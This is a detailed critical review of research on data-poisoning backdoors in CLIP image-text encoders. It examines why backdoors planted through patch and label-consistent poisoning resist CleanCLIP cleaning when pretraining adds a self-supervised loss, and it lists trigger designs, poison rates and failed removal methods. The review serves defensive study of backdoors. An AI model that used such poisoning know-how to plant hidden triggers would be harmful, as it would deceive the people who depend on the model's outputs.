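The encoders differed mainly in pretraining loss, but also in batch size. Verma and colleagues trained the contrastive-only encoders in batches of 256 pairs and the mixed-objective encoders in batches of 128, probably because of memory limits. SSL needs an altered copy of every image and caption, so 128 pairs with their copies take up about as much memory as 256 pairs without them.

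Batch size affects training in two ways. Smaller batches make the matching task easier, because the model has to pick out an image's caption from 128 candidates instead of 256. They also lead to more weight updates, since 64 passes through CC6M take 3 million steps with batches of 128 and 1.5 million with batches of 256. Both kinds of training started at the same learning rate, but the mixed-objective run updated its weights about twice as often per pass through the poisoned data. Either difference could make a backdoor harder or easier to remove.

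Bansal and colleagues pretrained their contrastive-only encoder in batches of 128, which allows a partial check on whether small batches make a backdoor hard to remove. CleanCLIP removed most of that encoder's backdoor with little loss of accuracy, even with one learning rate and no selection among epochs. The remaining ASR was above 5%, so the result isn't conclusive, but the encoder looks more like one that cleans easily than one that resists cleaning. Small batches alone therefore probably don't explain the resistance. The direct test would be to train a contrastive-only encoder in Verma and colleagues' set-up with batches of 128, but they do not report doing this.

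Verma and colleagues also chose checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) differently for the two objectives. They kept the most accurate checkpoint from each contrastive-only run. The mixed-objective runs reached higher accuracy, but from each of these they kept the checkpoint closest in accuracy to the contrastive-only one, to make the effect of cleaning easier to compare.

According to the abstract, objectives that lead to higher accuracy go together with backdoors that are harder to remove. But higher accuracy itself can't explain the difference in cleaning on CC6M, because the two encoders started from nearly the same accuracy, 23.76% and 23.86%. The cause must be something about training with SSL or one of the other differences described here. The claimed correlation also rests on only two objectives, and a third that raised accuracy by some other means might leave a backdoor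 that is easy to remove.

The drawback of matching is that one encoder was at its peak and the other was not. If the mixed-objective checkpoint came from before the peak, the model had seen the poisoned pairs fewer times than it would by the end, which should make the backdoor easier to remove, so the comparison would understate the difference. However, the learning rate falls gradually to near zero over a run, so the weights are still changing a lot at an early checkpoint, and such a model may react differently to fine-tuning. Verma and colleagues do not report cleaning a mixed-objective encoder at its peak, which is the model a developer would release.

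The match also makes it hard to judge their advice to pretrain with MMCL alone so that cleaning remains possible. They write that this might slightly reduce accuracy, but their tables contain only the matched checkpoints. Their contrastive-only baseline may also be weak. Pretrained on CC3M, it reached 16.00%, while Bansal and colleagues got 19.06% with the same loss, architecture and dataset. The 19.06% is also higher than the 17.04% of the mixed-objective encoder.

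A more serious gap is that the paper describes no comparison with an unpoisoned encoder of each kind. The accuracy left after cleaning depends both on how aggressively one must fine-tune to remove the backdoor and on how much that fine-tuning reduces accuracy even without a backdoor. If mixed-objective encoders tolerate aggressive fine-tuning less well, they would do badly in this test even if their backdoors were no harder to remove. Fine-tuning a clean encoder of each kind at the same learning rates would separate the two effects.

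The experiments do not separate the parts of SSL either. The loss has one half for images and one for texts, and every mixed-objective encoder was trained with both. The trigger is in the image, so the image half seems more likely to make the backdoor resist cleaning, but the text half affects the embeddings of the banana captions, which the embeddings of the attacker's images have to be near. Verma and colleagues name SLIP, by Mu and colleagues, as a popular method with this kind of objective. But SLIP applies self-supervision only to images, so their results do not show that backdoors in SLIP models resist cleaning. The altered images could also matter, since only the mixed-objective encoders were pretrained on any.

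### A stronger model, another architecture and another attack

Accuracies of 16% to 24% are low, and a weak model may be easier to damage. Verma and colleagues therefore also poisoned a CLIP checkpoint trained by others, by training it further on the poisoned CC6M at a learning rate of 0.0000005, two thousand times lower than in the runs from scratch. The checkpoint was presumably OpenAI's, since the poisoned versions score about 60% on ImageNet, close to the 59.6% of OpenAI's ResNet-50.

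Pretraining with MMCL produced a model with 60.30% accuracy and a 99.20% attack success rate (ASR). Adding SSL to MMCL gave 59.81% accuracy and a 90.24% ASR. Cleaning then lowered the first model's accuracy by 17% in relative terms, to roughly 50%, and the second's by 33%, to roughly 40%.

If the checkpoint was OpenAI's, both models had already trained for a long time with MMCL alone, and SSL was added only while the model learned the backdoor. Adding it at that stage was enough to make the backdoor twice as hard to remove. The experiment therefore suggests that the loss used while the model learns the backdoor matters more than the loss used for most of pretraining. ASR was again a poor guide to how hard a backdoor is to remove, because the backdoor that worked less often was harder to remove.

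The contrastive result is less encouraging than the results for models trained from scratch. Bansal and colleagues reduced the ASR of a model of this kind to 17% with a relative accuracy loss of 2%, while Verma and colleagues needed a 17% loss to reach an ASR of 5%. The two groups used different amounts of poison and different amounts of trusted data (250,000 pairs against 100,000), so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the accuracy loss may come from removing the last part of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on 100,000 web captions can also make a model trained on 400 million pairs worse, even if it has no backdoor. The unpoisoned control would have been especially helpful here for measuring that effect.

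Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the 17%. For this experiment, Verma and colleagues list 69 learning rates for the model poisoned with MMCL and 85 for the one poisoned with MMCL plus SSL. Only 62 of the 85 are distinct, because 23 values appear twice.

They also replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer (ViT), an image encoder that cuts the picture into squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. They trained it from scratch on CC6M with 3,000 poisoned pairs. The contrastive-only ViT lost 30% of its accuracy in cleaning and the mixed-objective ViT lost 41%. This is the least well documented of the experiments. The appendix lists learning rates for the other cleaning runs but not for the ViT, and the table of starting accuracies omits it too. A narrow search over learning rates could account for some of the 30% loss.

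The remaining variation is the label-consistent attack. Verma and colleagues put 3,000 patched banana pictures into CC6M and trained both kinds of ResNet-50 encoder from scratch. The two backdoors were about equally strong. The contrastive-only encoder had an ASR of 88.27% and an accuracy of 22.96%, compared with 88.01% and 23.09% for the mixed-objective encoder. During cleaning, the contrastive-only encoder gained 10% in accuracy, while the mixed-objective encoder lost 16%. The researchers tried 44 learning rates on the contrastive-only encoder and 71 on the mixed-objective one.

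Cleaning also trains the model further, so it can raise accuracy, as the 10% gain shows. CleanCLIP gives a contrastive-only encoder its first training with SSL, which Mu and colleagues found tends to make CLIP models more accurate. A mixed-objective encoder already had that benefit from pretraining, so some of the difference between the two could come from gains that were still available only to the contrastive-only encoder. In the main comparison the gains were only 1% and 3%, so this can't account for much of a 45% loss.

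The table below shows the relative change in accuracy, in percent, for the best candidate with an ASR of at most 5% in each of the five comparisons.

| Experiment | MMCL | MMCL plus SSL | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch on CC3M, patch attack | +3 | −17 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 from scratch on CC6M, patch attack | +1 | −45 | 46 |
| ResNet-50 from scratch on CC6M, label-consistent attack | +10 | −16 | 26 |
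| ViT from scratch on CC6M, patch attack | −30 | −41 | 11 |
| Existing CLIP checkpoint poisoned on CC6M, patch attack | −17 | −33 | 16 |

In the last two rows, the model poisoned with MMCL alone also fails the criterion for successful cleaning, so CleanCLIP does not always work on models that learned their backdoor this way. The ViT trained with MMCL alone lost a larger share of its accuracy than the ResNet-50 trained on CC3M with both MMCL and SSL. The architecture, and perhaps the way the researchers tuned it, can therefore matter as much as the loss. In all five rows, though, removing the backdoor reduced accuracy more when SSL was added to the pretraining objective.

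The agreement of all five rows is weaker evidence than it sounds because the rows are not independent tests. The description of the training gives one batch size for MMCL and another for MMCL plus SSL, without exceptions, so the difference in batch size probably confounds all five comparisons. Each figure also seems to come from a single pretraining run, since Verma and colleagues mention no repeats with another random seed and give no error bars. The large number of cleaning runs doesn't make up for this, because every run in a cell starts from the same encoder and is affected by any peculiarity of that encoder. Chance could perhaps produce the 11 points for the ViT, but it is hard to believe that it produced the 46 points on CC6M.

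Some of the 85 learning rates are duplicates, perhaps because Verma and colleagues repeated those runs. If so, the repeated runs would show how much the outcome of cleaning varies between identical attempts, but the paper does not compare them.

### When to stop cleaning

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure accuracy but not ASR. To see what that means in practice, Verma and colleagues plotted both after every epoch and traced each model's path. They show three learning rates for each of the CC6M encoders in the main text and the rest in an appendix.

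The contrastive-only encoder moved smoothly towards high accuracy and low ASR, after which more epochs changed little. Raising the learning rate lowered the ASR without hurting accuracy. A defender can therefore clean such a model for as long as the budget allows and keep the last version, provided the learning rate is high enough. The lowest rates in the search, around one billionth, would leave the weights almost unchanged, so both the accuracy and the backdoor would remain intact.

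The mixed-objective encoder changed erratically during fine-tuning. In all three runs, the best candidate with an ASR of at most 5% came from the middle of fine-tuning. After that, the model could lose accuracy while its ASR rose again. The rise is strange because the trusted pairs contain no trigger and so could not teach the model the backdoor again. Perhaps the large early updates only disrupt the response to the patch, and the model partly restores it while recovering other features learned in pretraining.

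A defender who can't measure the ASR has no good way to choose the right epoch. The model from the last epoch can have a lower accuracy and a higher ASR than an earlier one. Choosing by accuracy is probably worse, since every model with an ASR below 5% had lost a good part of its accuracy, and the most accurate models are likely to be those that the cleaning barely changed. The accuracies of 14.16% and 13.05% in the main table are therefore upper limits on what a real defender could have got from the same runs.

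However, a difference in learning rates weakens the contrast between smooth and erratic paths. On CC6M, the learning rates went up to 0.00003 for the contrastive-only encoder and 0.003 for the mixed-objective encoder, and high learning rates make any training less steady. A fair comparison of smoothness would use only the rates the two encoders share, but Verma and colleagues do not discuss one. On CC3M, both encoders used the same learning rates, so the difference in accuracy there does not have this problem, but they describe the paths only for CC6M.

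### Five poisoned pairs in the trusted data

CleanCLIP assumes that the trusted pairs contain no poison. To test what happens when a few poisoned pairs get through, Verma and colleagues put 5 or 10 into the 100,000. A random sample of the same size from the pretraining data would contain about 50 poisoned pairs, so 5 corresponds to a review that caught nine out of ten of them.

Five poisoned pairs were enough to spoil the cleaning for both kinds of encoder. Over 20 epochs, the model trains on those pairs a total of 100 times, and each time the MMCL term pulls a patched picture towards a banana caption. For the contrastive-only encoders, the best models that kept their accuracy had an ASR of around 30% to 50%. The mixed-objective encoder trained on CC6M reached an ASR of 5% only after losing about 80% of its accuracy, which left it at about 5% accuracy, too low to be useful. On CC3M, no version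 of the mixed-objective encoder had an ASR below 90%.

The learning rates may explain the last of these results, which looks like the most extreme. For the contaminated runs on CC3M, Verma and colleagues list only eight rates, from 0.0000001 to 0.00003. With fully clean data, they had searched from 0.00001 to 0.004 on the same dataset. Most of the contaminated runs therefore used rates below the minimum of the earlier search, and perhaps none was high enough to remove the backdoor even without the five poisoned pairs. The contrastive-only encoder did get down to between 30% and 50%, so the two encoders still differ. But the claim that five poisoned pairs make cleaning "completely ineffective" for mixed-objective encoders needs a control with the same eight rates and fully clean data. The CC6M result is firmer, because that search went up to 0.0007.

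Verma and colleagues also report different measures for the two kinds of encoder in this experiment. For the contrastive-only encoders they give the ASR at full accuracy, and for the mixed-objective encoder on CC6M they give the accuracy at a low ASR. They do not report how much accuracy a contrastive-only encoder would lose in reaching a 5% ASR with contaminated data, so the size of the gap between the two kinds is unknown.

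They nevertheless cite these runs as a reason to pretrain with MMCL alone, arguing that a developer could then remove backdoors even if a few poisoned examples remain in the trusted data. This is too optimistic, because an ASR of 30% to 50% means the model still labels 15,000 to 25,000 of the 50,000 triggered test images as bananas. An attacker who can submit a handful of triggered images would soon get one misclassified.

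Such contamination is more likely with some attacks than with others. A person reading through 100,000 pairs has a fair chance of noticing a helicopter described as a banana, but could easily miss the small patch on a correctly captioned banana in the label-consistent attack.

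## Attempts to clean the encoders that resisted

Verma and colleagues made six more attempts to clean the mixed-objective encoder they had trained on CC6M, which had lost 45% of its accuracy in the main comparison. Each attempt changed one part of the cleaning procedure, so each tested a different guess about why CleanCLIP failed. None met their criterion for success, though cleaning for longer roughly halved the loss of accuracy. Cleaning with more data seemed to double it.

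For the other four attempts, the paper shows scatter plots and concludes that no model reached a low ASR while keeping its original accuracy. It doesn't report the best accuracy at an ASR of at most 5%, so these changes may have reduced the problem even though they didn't solve it.

### A loss the encoder had not seen before

Cleaning might fail because this encoder was already pretrained with both terms of the CleanCLIP loss, so fine-tuning would change the weights little.

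To test this, Verma and colleagues added a third term to the cleaning loss. They took it from deep clustering, a method for training image encoders without human labels. Every trusted image gets one of 1,000 machine-made labels, called pseudo-labels, and a linear classifier on top of the image encoder learns to predict them. Write $\hat{y}_j$ for the pseudo-label of image $I_j$ and $w_c$ for the classifier's weight vector for label $c$. The added term is the usual classification loss:

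$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeepClust}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle w_{\hat{y}_j},\,u_j\rangle}}{\sum_{c=1}^{1000}e^{\langle w_c,\,u_j\rangle}}$$

Training updates both the encoder and the classifier, so the image embeddings $u_j$ move until images with the same pseudo-label are easy to separate from the rest.

The pseudo-labels came from two sources. In one version, Verma and colleagues sorted the encoder's own image features into 1,000 clusters and started a new classifier each time they recomputed the clusters. In the other, they used SigLIP, a much stronger image-text model with a zero-shot accuracy of 83.08% on ImageNet, to assign each image an ImageNet class. They call this a cheating experiment, meant only to find the upper limit of what deep clustering could do. The appendix lists nine learning rates and eight weights, from 0.1 to 50, for the new term.

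Neither version removed the backdoor. Verma and colleagues conclude that the overlap between the pretraining and cleaning losses can't be the whole explanation, and that these encoders must have learned the backdoor more strongly.

The result shows that not every new loss is enough, but a new loss of the right kind may still be necessary. The SigLIP version is the better test because clusters made from the encoder's own features contain little that the encoder doesn't already represent, and a linear classifier could fit them without changing the encoder much.

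The cleaning loss also kept MMCL and SSL, which had both been used in pretraining and may have held the encoder near its starting point. Reusing a pretraining loss does not in itself make the test unfair, since CleanCLIP also reused MMCL when it succeeded on contrastive-only encoders. But here two losses were reused, and one of them acts on the same image embeddings that deep clustering is supposed to rearrange. They would matter much less when deep clustering has a weight of 50, so this objection applies mainly to the runs with small weights.

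A bigger problem is the lack of a positive control. Verma and colleagues don't report trying to clean a contrastive-only encoder with MMCL plus deep clustering, where deep clustering would also be a new loss. If that also failed, deep clustering would be bad at removing backdoors, and its failure on the mixed-objective encoder would not be evidence about repeated losses.

The altered images are another possible factor. A contrastive-only encoder is first trained on them during cleaning, which may be why its response to the patch weakens. The deep-clustering term, as Verma and colleagues define it, adds no alterations that a mixed-objective encoder hasn't already been trained on.

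The paper's own explanation, that the poisoning was stronger, also has a problem. The attack worked about equally well on both kinds of encoder before cleaning, so "stronger" means little more than "harder to remove".

### Pushing the weights away from where they were

Two attempts disturbed the weights directly, on the idea that ordinary fine-tuning stays too close to the poisoned model. After all the weights are damaged, training on the trusted pairs should restore what the model needs to fit those pairs, but not the response to the patch.

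The first of these was heavy L2 regularisation, which Zhu, Cui and colleagues had proposed as a way to remove backdoors in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (2023). L2 regularisation normally adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \mu\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and a weight stays large only if the rest of the loss keeps pushing it back. Verma and colleagues combined the penalty with MMCL, with SSL and with both, using nine strengths from 0.2 to 100 and eight learning rates, but none of the 216 combinations worked.

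The attempts are less varied than one would expect from their number. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so once the penalty dominates the loss, multiplying it by five hardly changes the optimiser's steps. Penalty strengths of 20, 50 and 100 may therefore have amounted to nearly the same experiment.

The second method was shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020) to help a trained network learn better from further training. It changes the weights once, before fine-tuning begins:

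$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_0 + p_0, \qquad p_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad 0<\lambda<1$$

The method multiplies every starting weight in $\theta_0$ by the same factor $\lambda$, then adds a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The multiplication preserves the ratios between weights, but the noise changes them, and it affects small weights most relative to their size. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the random number is 0.01, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.055, while a weight of 0.002 becomes 0.0118, almost six times its old value. If the backdoor depended on many small weights and ordinary recognition on large ones, the right amount of noise would erase the backdoor and preserve most of the model's ordinary recognition.

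Verma and colleagues tried 75 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\sigma$, according to the main text (the appendix lists more). They measured the accuracy and ASR of each disturbed model and chose the most accurate one with an ASR below 15%. They tried to clean only that model, with eight learning rates for 20 epochs, but this also failed.

Noise brought the ASR below 15% in at least one model before any cleaning, but a model with ruined weights also has a low ASR. Verma and colleagues don't say which of two failures followed. The ASR may have climbed back during fine-tuning, which would mean the noise had only hidden the backdoor, or it may have stayed low while the accuracy never recovered, which would mean the noise had destroyed too much.

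Their way of choosing a model also limits the result. They cleaned only the model that was most accurate before fine-tuning, and not the other 74. A model with more noise might have started with lower accuracy but ended with higher accuracy.

Both methods also damage everything the encoder has learned, wherever the backdoor is. Training on 100,000 pairs then has to restore what the encoder learned from 6 million, and even an encoder without a backdoor might not recover.

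### More self-supervision and more time

Bansal and colleagues found that a larger weight on the SSL term lowered ASR in contrastive-only encoders with almost no loss of accuracy. A larger weight should also help with the mixed-objective encoder if that encoder only needs a stronger version of the same cleaning. Verma and colleagues tried SSL weights of 2, 4, 6 and 8, each with four learning rates. None of the runs succeeded, and they saw no clear trend as the weight rose.

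The optimiser affects how to read this as well. A weight of 8 gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMCL}} + 8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} = 8\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMCL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}\right)$$

and AdamW largely cancels the 8 outside the brackets. Raising the SSL weight therefore doesn't push the encoder harder. It mostly reduces the influence of MMCL, and at very high weights the method turns into fine-tuning with SSL alone, which had already failed on this encoder.

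The lack of a trend fits the first guess. If the encoder has already learned to do what SSL rewards, giving SSL more weight in the loss should have little effect on the backdoor. But the deep-clustering experiment seemed to count against that guess, so the two results together do not settle whether it is right.

But raising the SSL weight can also fail to clean an encoder pretrained without SSL. *Perturb and Recover* reports attempts to clean a ResNet-50 CLIP that had learned a striped trigger through the image-text loss alone. SSL weights as high as 1,000 lowered the model's accuracy but barely changed the ASR. The trigger may have mattered more than the pretraining loss in this case, since stripes remain recognisable after AutoAugment's distortions.

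Only longer cleaning clearly helped. When Verma and colleagues extended it from 20 epochs to 50 and 100, the relative accuracy loss fell from 45% to about 24%. The most accurate model with an ASR of at most 5% now had an accuracy of about 18%, up from 13.05% with 20 epochs. The poisoned encoder had an accuracy of 23.86% before cleaning.

They count this as another failure, which is correct by their criterion. But after 20 epochs, the CC6M encoder had seemed far more resistant than its CC3M counterpart, which lost 17%. After 100 epochs, most of that difference disappears, so a good part of the 45% came from stopping too early.

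100 epochs is not an obvious limit either. Fine-tuning for that long shows the encoder 10 million pairs, counting repeats, compared with 384 million during 64 epochs of pretraining on CC6M, so a defender could reasonably continue several times longer. It is unknown whether the loss would keep shrinking, because the encoder may have little left to learn from the same 100,000 pairs after so many repeats.

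Some of the gain may also have come from searching over more models. If Verma and colleagues ran all 13 listed rates at both lengths and checked every epoch, they had 1,950 candidate models to choose from, compared with 460 in the baseline. This encoder's accuracy and ASR fluctuate during cleaning, so a larger pool is more likely to include a model that has high accuracy and low ASR by chance. The longer runs also included a learning rate of 0.0002, which the baseline did not.

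### Why twice the data did worse

The remaining attempt doubled the trusted set to 200,000 pairs and kept the 20 epochs. Lowering the ASR to at most 5% now removed about 90% of the model's accuracy, leaving roughly 2.4%. This is surprising because more clean data should help, or at least do no harm. The encoder sees more varied images and, at the same batch size, takes twice as many training steps, which should also help if longer cleaning does.

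Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that more data doesn't solve the problem, but they don't discuss why it would make the problem twice as bad. The most likely reason is the learning rates, which their appendix lists for every experiment. The next table counts the rates in the middle of the range, above 0.00003 and below 0.001.

| Change to the cleaning procedure | Learning rates listed | Rates in the middle range | Relative accuracy loss |
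|---|---|---|---|
| None (100,000 pairs, 20 epochs) | 23 | 10 | 45% |
| 50 and 100 epochs | 13 | 10 | about 24% |
| 200,000 pairs | 14 | 1 | about 90% |
| Deep clustering | 9 | 6 | not stated |
| L2 regularisation | 8 | 2 | not stated |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 9 | 6 | not stated |
| SSL weights of 2 to 8 | 4 | 3 | not stated |

With 200,000 pairs, the only learning rate tested in that range was 0.0001, and the next highest was ten times larger. Eleven of the 14 rates were 0.00001 or lower, and most of those were probably too low to affect this encoder. The baseline search included five rates between 0.00004 and 0.00009 and four more from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

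Higher learning rates tend to lower both ASR and accuracy in this encoder. Perhaps 0.0001 was too low to bring the ASR down to 5%, while 0.001 brought it down but ruined the model. If so, the search would show an enormous loss of accuracy, even if a rate of 0.0004 would have given a better result than anything in the baseline. This is a guess, because Verma and colleagues don't say which rate produced each best model. But they concentrated the rates for several later experiments between 0.0001 and 0.0005, which suggests that they had found the best models there.

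The guess is easy to check without training anything, because 13 of the 14 rates also appear in the baseline search. If the best baseline model from those 13 rates also lost about 90% of its accuracy, the extra data did no harm. If it lost only 45%, the oddity is real and needs another explanation.

The gap in the learning rates explains the result without assuming that any of the added pairs were poisoned, and Verma and colleagues describe the larger set as guaranteed clean. Contamination would otherwise be a possible explanation, since five poisoned pairs had been enough to raise the loss on this encoder to about 80%, close to the 90% here.

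CleanCLIP can be very sensitive to the learning rate. *Perturb and Recover*, again using the striped trigger, reports an ASR of 89.1% after cleaning at a rate of 0.00001, 62.3% at 0.00002 and 16.8% at 0.00003. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.0% and then 49.8% over the same rates. Since a threefold change in the rate can have this much effect, a search that tries rates tenfold apart can easily miss the best result.

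Tuning can also lower ASR with little loss of accuracy. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack with an optimised trigger and reported that CleanCLIP left the attacked model with an ASR of 89.6% and an accuracy of 54.0%. The retuned version of CleanCLIP in *Perturb and Recover* reached an ASR of 40.1% and an accuracy of 53.8%. Both examples come from models poisoned without SSL, so they don't show what a better search would achieve on a mixed-objective encoder.

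A wider search can only improve the best result, so each loss in the table is an upper limit on the smallest loss the method could achieve. The 45% and 90% figures depend on both the encoder and the search, and only the search changed enough to explain the twofold difference.

The same caution applies to the four attempts without figures. The search for shrink-and-perturb included no rate between 0.0002 and 0.001, and the search for L2 regularisation included only 0.0001 and 0.0005 in the middle range. These searches are reasonable for a first look but too sparse to support the broader claim that such methods can't work.

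A flawed search grid can explain the strange 90%. The main comparison is more reliable because the two CC3M encoders went through identical searches, so a flawed grid can't explain the gap between the two pretraining objectives.

### Not removed, or not removable

The ASR fell to 5% or below in all three rows of the table that have a figure. The backdoor was removable in that sense, but Verma and colleagues did not find a way to remove it that left the rest of the encoder intact. They reasonably call this an open research problem. Their advice to pretrain with MMCL alone depends on the problem remaining unsolved.

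Part of the accuracy loss may come from the cleaning procedure itself, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The experiments here lack a control in which an unpoisoned model is cleaned, but *Perturb and Recover* includes one. Its own cleaning method lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned ResNet-50 CLIP from 59.6% to 54.3%, about as much as it lowered the accuracy of poisoned ones.

Several plausible treatments are also missing from the experiments on mixed-objective encoders:

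- Supervised fine-tuning on images with human-checked labels. The SigLIP experiment comes closest, but its labels came from another model, and MMCL and SSL remained in the loss.
- Cleaning with MMCL and deep clustering but without SSL, so that only one old term holds the encoder in place.
- New kinds of image alteration during cleaning, chosen to differ from those in pretraining.
- Pruning, which deletes individual neurons that seem to serve the backdoor.
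- Later defences such as the one in *Perturb and Recover*, which explicitly pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model.

Some of these gaps exist because, when Verma and colleagues chose what to study, they considered CleanCLIP the only published method that could clean a finished CLIP model. They could have filled others by combining what they already had differently. For instance, they tried more epochs and more data separately, but report no run with 200,000 pairs, 100 epochs and a dense set of learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001.

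## Explanations for the resistance and what each predicts

Calling the backdoor in mixed-objective encoders stronger, as Verma and colleagues do, leaves its resistance unexplained. There are at least four candidate causes:

- Cross-modal link: the backdoor is an association between the trigger in images and a word in captions, and training on each modality separately breaks it. Bansal and colleagues give this as the reason CleanCLIP works.
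- Visual feature: SSL on poisoned images trains the image encoder to respond to the trigger even when the image is distorted, so later distortions don't dislodge the response. This is an inference from research on image-only models.
- Spent loss: an encoder that already has a low SSL loss gets little from more training on it. Verma and colleagues tested a version of this idea. The calculation below is an inference from the loss formula.
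- Augmentation overlap: CleanCLIP works only if its image alterations resemble the trigger. Singh, Croce and Hein argue this in *Perturb and Recover*.

The two published explanations are about why CleanCLIP works or fails in general, so using them to explain the difference between pretraining objectives is a further inference.

### A link between the trigger and a word

If Bansal and colleagues are right about the link, SSL on clean data should remove the backdoor from any encoder, and MMCL should preserve the correct associations.

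The trigger's effect on embeddings was measured by adding the Blended trigger to 500 ImageNet images. The distance for each image was 2 minus twice the cosine similarity between its embeddings with and without the trigger.

| Image encoder | Average distance | Cosine similarity this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 |
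| Poisoned, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training the image encoder to predict the labels of 50,000 clean ImageNet images, without captions, reduced the patch attack's success rate to 0% and raised accuracy to 40.86%, because the model now had labelled examples to learn from.

These distances depend only on the image encoder. In the poisoned model, it gives a triggered picture an embedding almost unrelated to that of the original picture. The backdoor therefore needs both an image encoder that moves triggered pictures to one region and a text encoder that puts "banana" in the same region.

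The SSL formula has no term for whether those regions coincide. Suppose one rotates all the image embeddings together, which means multiplying each by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$. Then

$$\langle Qu_j,\,Q\tilde{u}_k\rangle = \langle u_j,\,\tilde{u}_k\rangle$$

so the SSL loss stays the same, although the similarities between images and texts change. SSL can loosen the link only indirectly, by moving image and text embeddings without regard to each other. This fits the earlier result that fine-tuning with SSL alone removed the backdoor but also cost a third of the accuracy.

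The backdoor's survival when pretraining includes SSL doesn't contradict the link account, because the poisoned pairs are still in the data. Over 64 epochs, the model trains on 1,500 poisoned pairs a total of 96,000 times, and each time MMCL can restore whatever SSL has weakened.

The backdoor's resistance to clean fine-tuning still needs explaining, because once the poisoned pairs are gone, SSL should loosen the link between trigger and target in any encoder, whatever its history. A link that formed during 64 epochs of SSL may be of a kind that SSL doesn't disturb, since a weaker one would not have lasted. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain what makes such a link different.

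### A visual feature that survives distortion

Research on image-only models may help explain the difference. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that learns from images without labels or captions. The researchers pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch at random positions on half the training images of one class in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data.

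They pretrained models with six self-supervised methods, then trained a classifier on a small set of clean labels (for MAE, they fine-tuned the whole model). To measure the attack, they pasted the patch on all 5,000 validation images and counted the images of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. The figures are averages over ten trigger-target pairs.

| Method | Trains altered copies of an image to match | False positives, clean model | False positives, backdoored model |
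|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Yes | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Yes | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | No | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | No | 49 | 63 |
| MAE | No | 13 | 82 |

Saha and colleagues hypothesize that a patch looks nearly the same in both altered copies, so a model can easily match the copies by detecting the patch. Because the patch appears only with the target class, the model then associates the patch with that class. The table fits this hypothesis, but Jigsaw and RotNet were also much less accurate, at about 20%, and fine-tuning the whole MAE model may have removed part of its backdoor.

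A controlled test with MoCo v2 is better evidence. When the patch was in only one of the two copies, false positives fell from 461 to 52. The backdoor therefore depends on the patch appearing in both copies.

The same shortcut exists in CLIP pretraining with SSL. With 0.05% of pairs poisoned and batches of 128, a patched image has about a 6% chance of sharing its batch with another patched image. Otherwise, the encoder can pick out the right altered copy from the patch alone, if it still recognises the patch after AutoAugment rotates or recolours the picture. In the set-ups described here, MMCL matches only the unaltered picture with its caption, so a contrastive-only encoder gets no comparable training in recognising distorted patches.

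This explains the resistance only if a response that is stable under AutoAugment is also hard to remove by fine-tuning with AutoAugment. That assumption is reasonable because CleanCLIP uses the same alterations, but Saha and colleagues did not test it.

Their attack also differs from the patch attack on CLIP, where the patch appears on pictures of all kinds and only the caption connects it to bananas. The closest experiment in their paper put a patch on 6,500 random images, 5% of the data. Accuracy on patched images averaged 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean model. One patch lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 30.6%, while another had no effect. Self-supervision can thus make an encoder sensitive to a patch without associating the patch with a class, but it doesn't do so reliably.

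*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives a related reason to expect contrastive backdoors to be hard to defend against. It compares backdoors in ordinary supervised classifiers with backdoors in image-only contrastive models (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo), using small ResNet-18 networks. In both cases, it mostly puts the trigger only on images of the target class.

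Triggered images formed a separate cluster from the target class's clean images in the supervised classifiers, but overlapped with them in the contrastive models. Li and colleagues measured this overlap with an entanglement ratio, the share of a clean target-class image's nearest neighbours that are triggered images. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio was about 31%, roughly the same as the share that were clean target-class images.

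They also cut off a backdoored SimCLR encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on top of the remaining layers. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and ASR from 15.2% to 86.4%, so the encoder seems to build up its response to the trigger alongside its ordinary features.

This made the backdoors hard to remove by pruning. Li and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images. Deleting about 240 neurons removed the backdoor from the supervised classifier with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive models, ASR and accuracy fell together, and the defence worked only after they had pruned almost every neuron. Cleaning a mixed-objective CLIP encoder has a similar effect.

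The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues attribute the entanglement to the poisoned images themselves, which contain both the trigger and the ordinary features of the target class. This is true of the label-consistent attack on CLIP but not of the patch attack, whose images don't normally show the target class, bananas. If this kind of entanglement caused the resistance, label-consistent backdoors should be harder to remove from mixed-objective encoders. Verma and colleagues found the reverse on CC6M. Removing the backdoor reduced accuracy by 16% for the label-consistent attack and 45% for the patch attack. The label-consistent backdoor was weaker to begin with, which may explain some of the gap.

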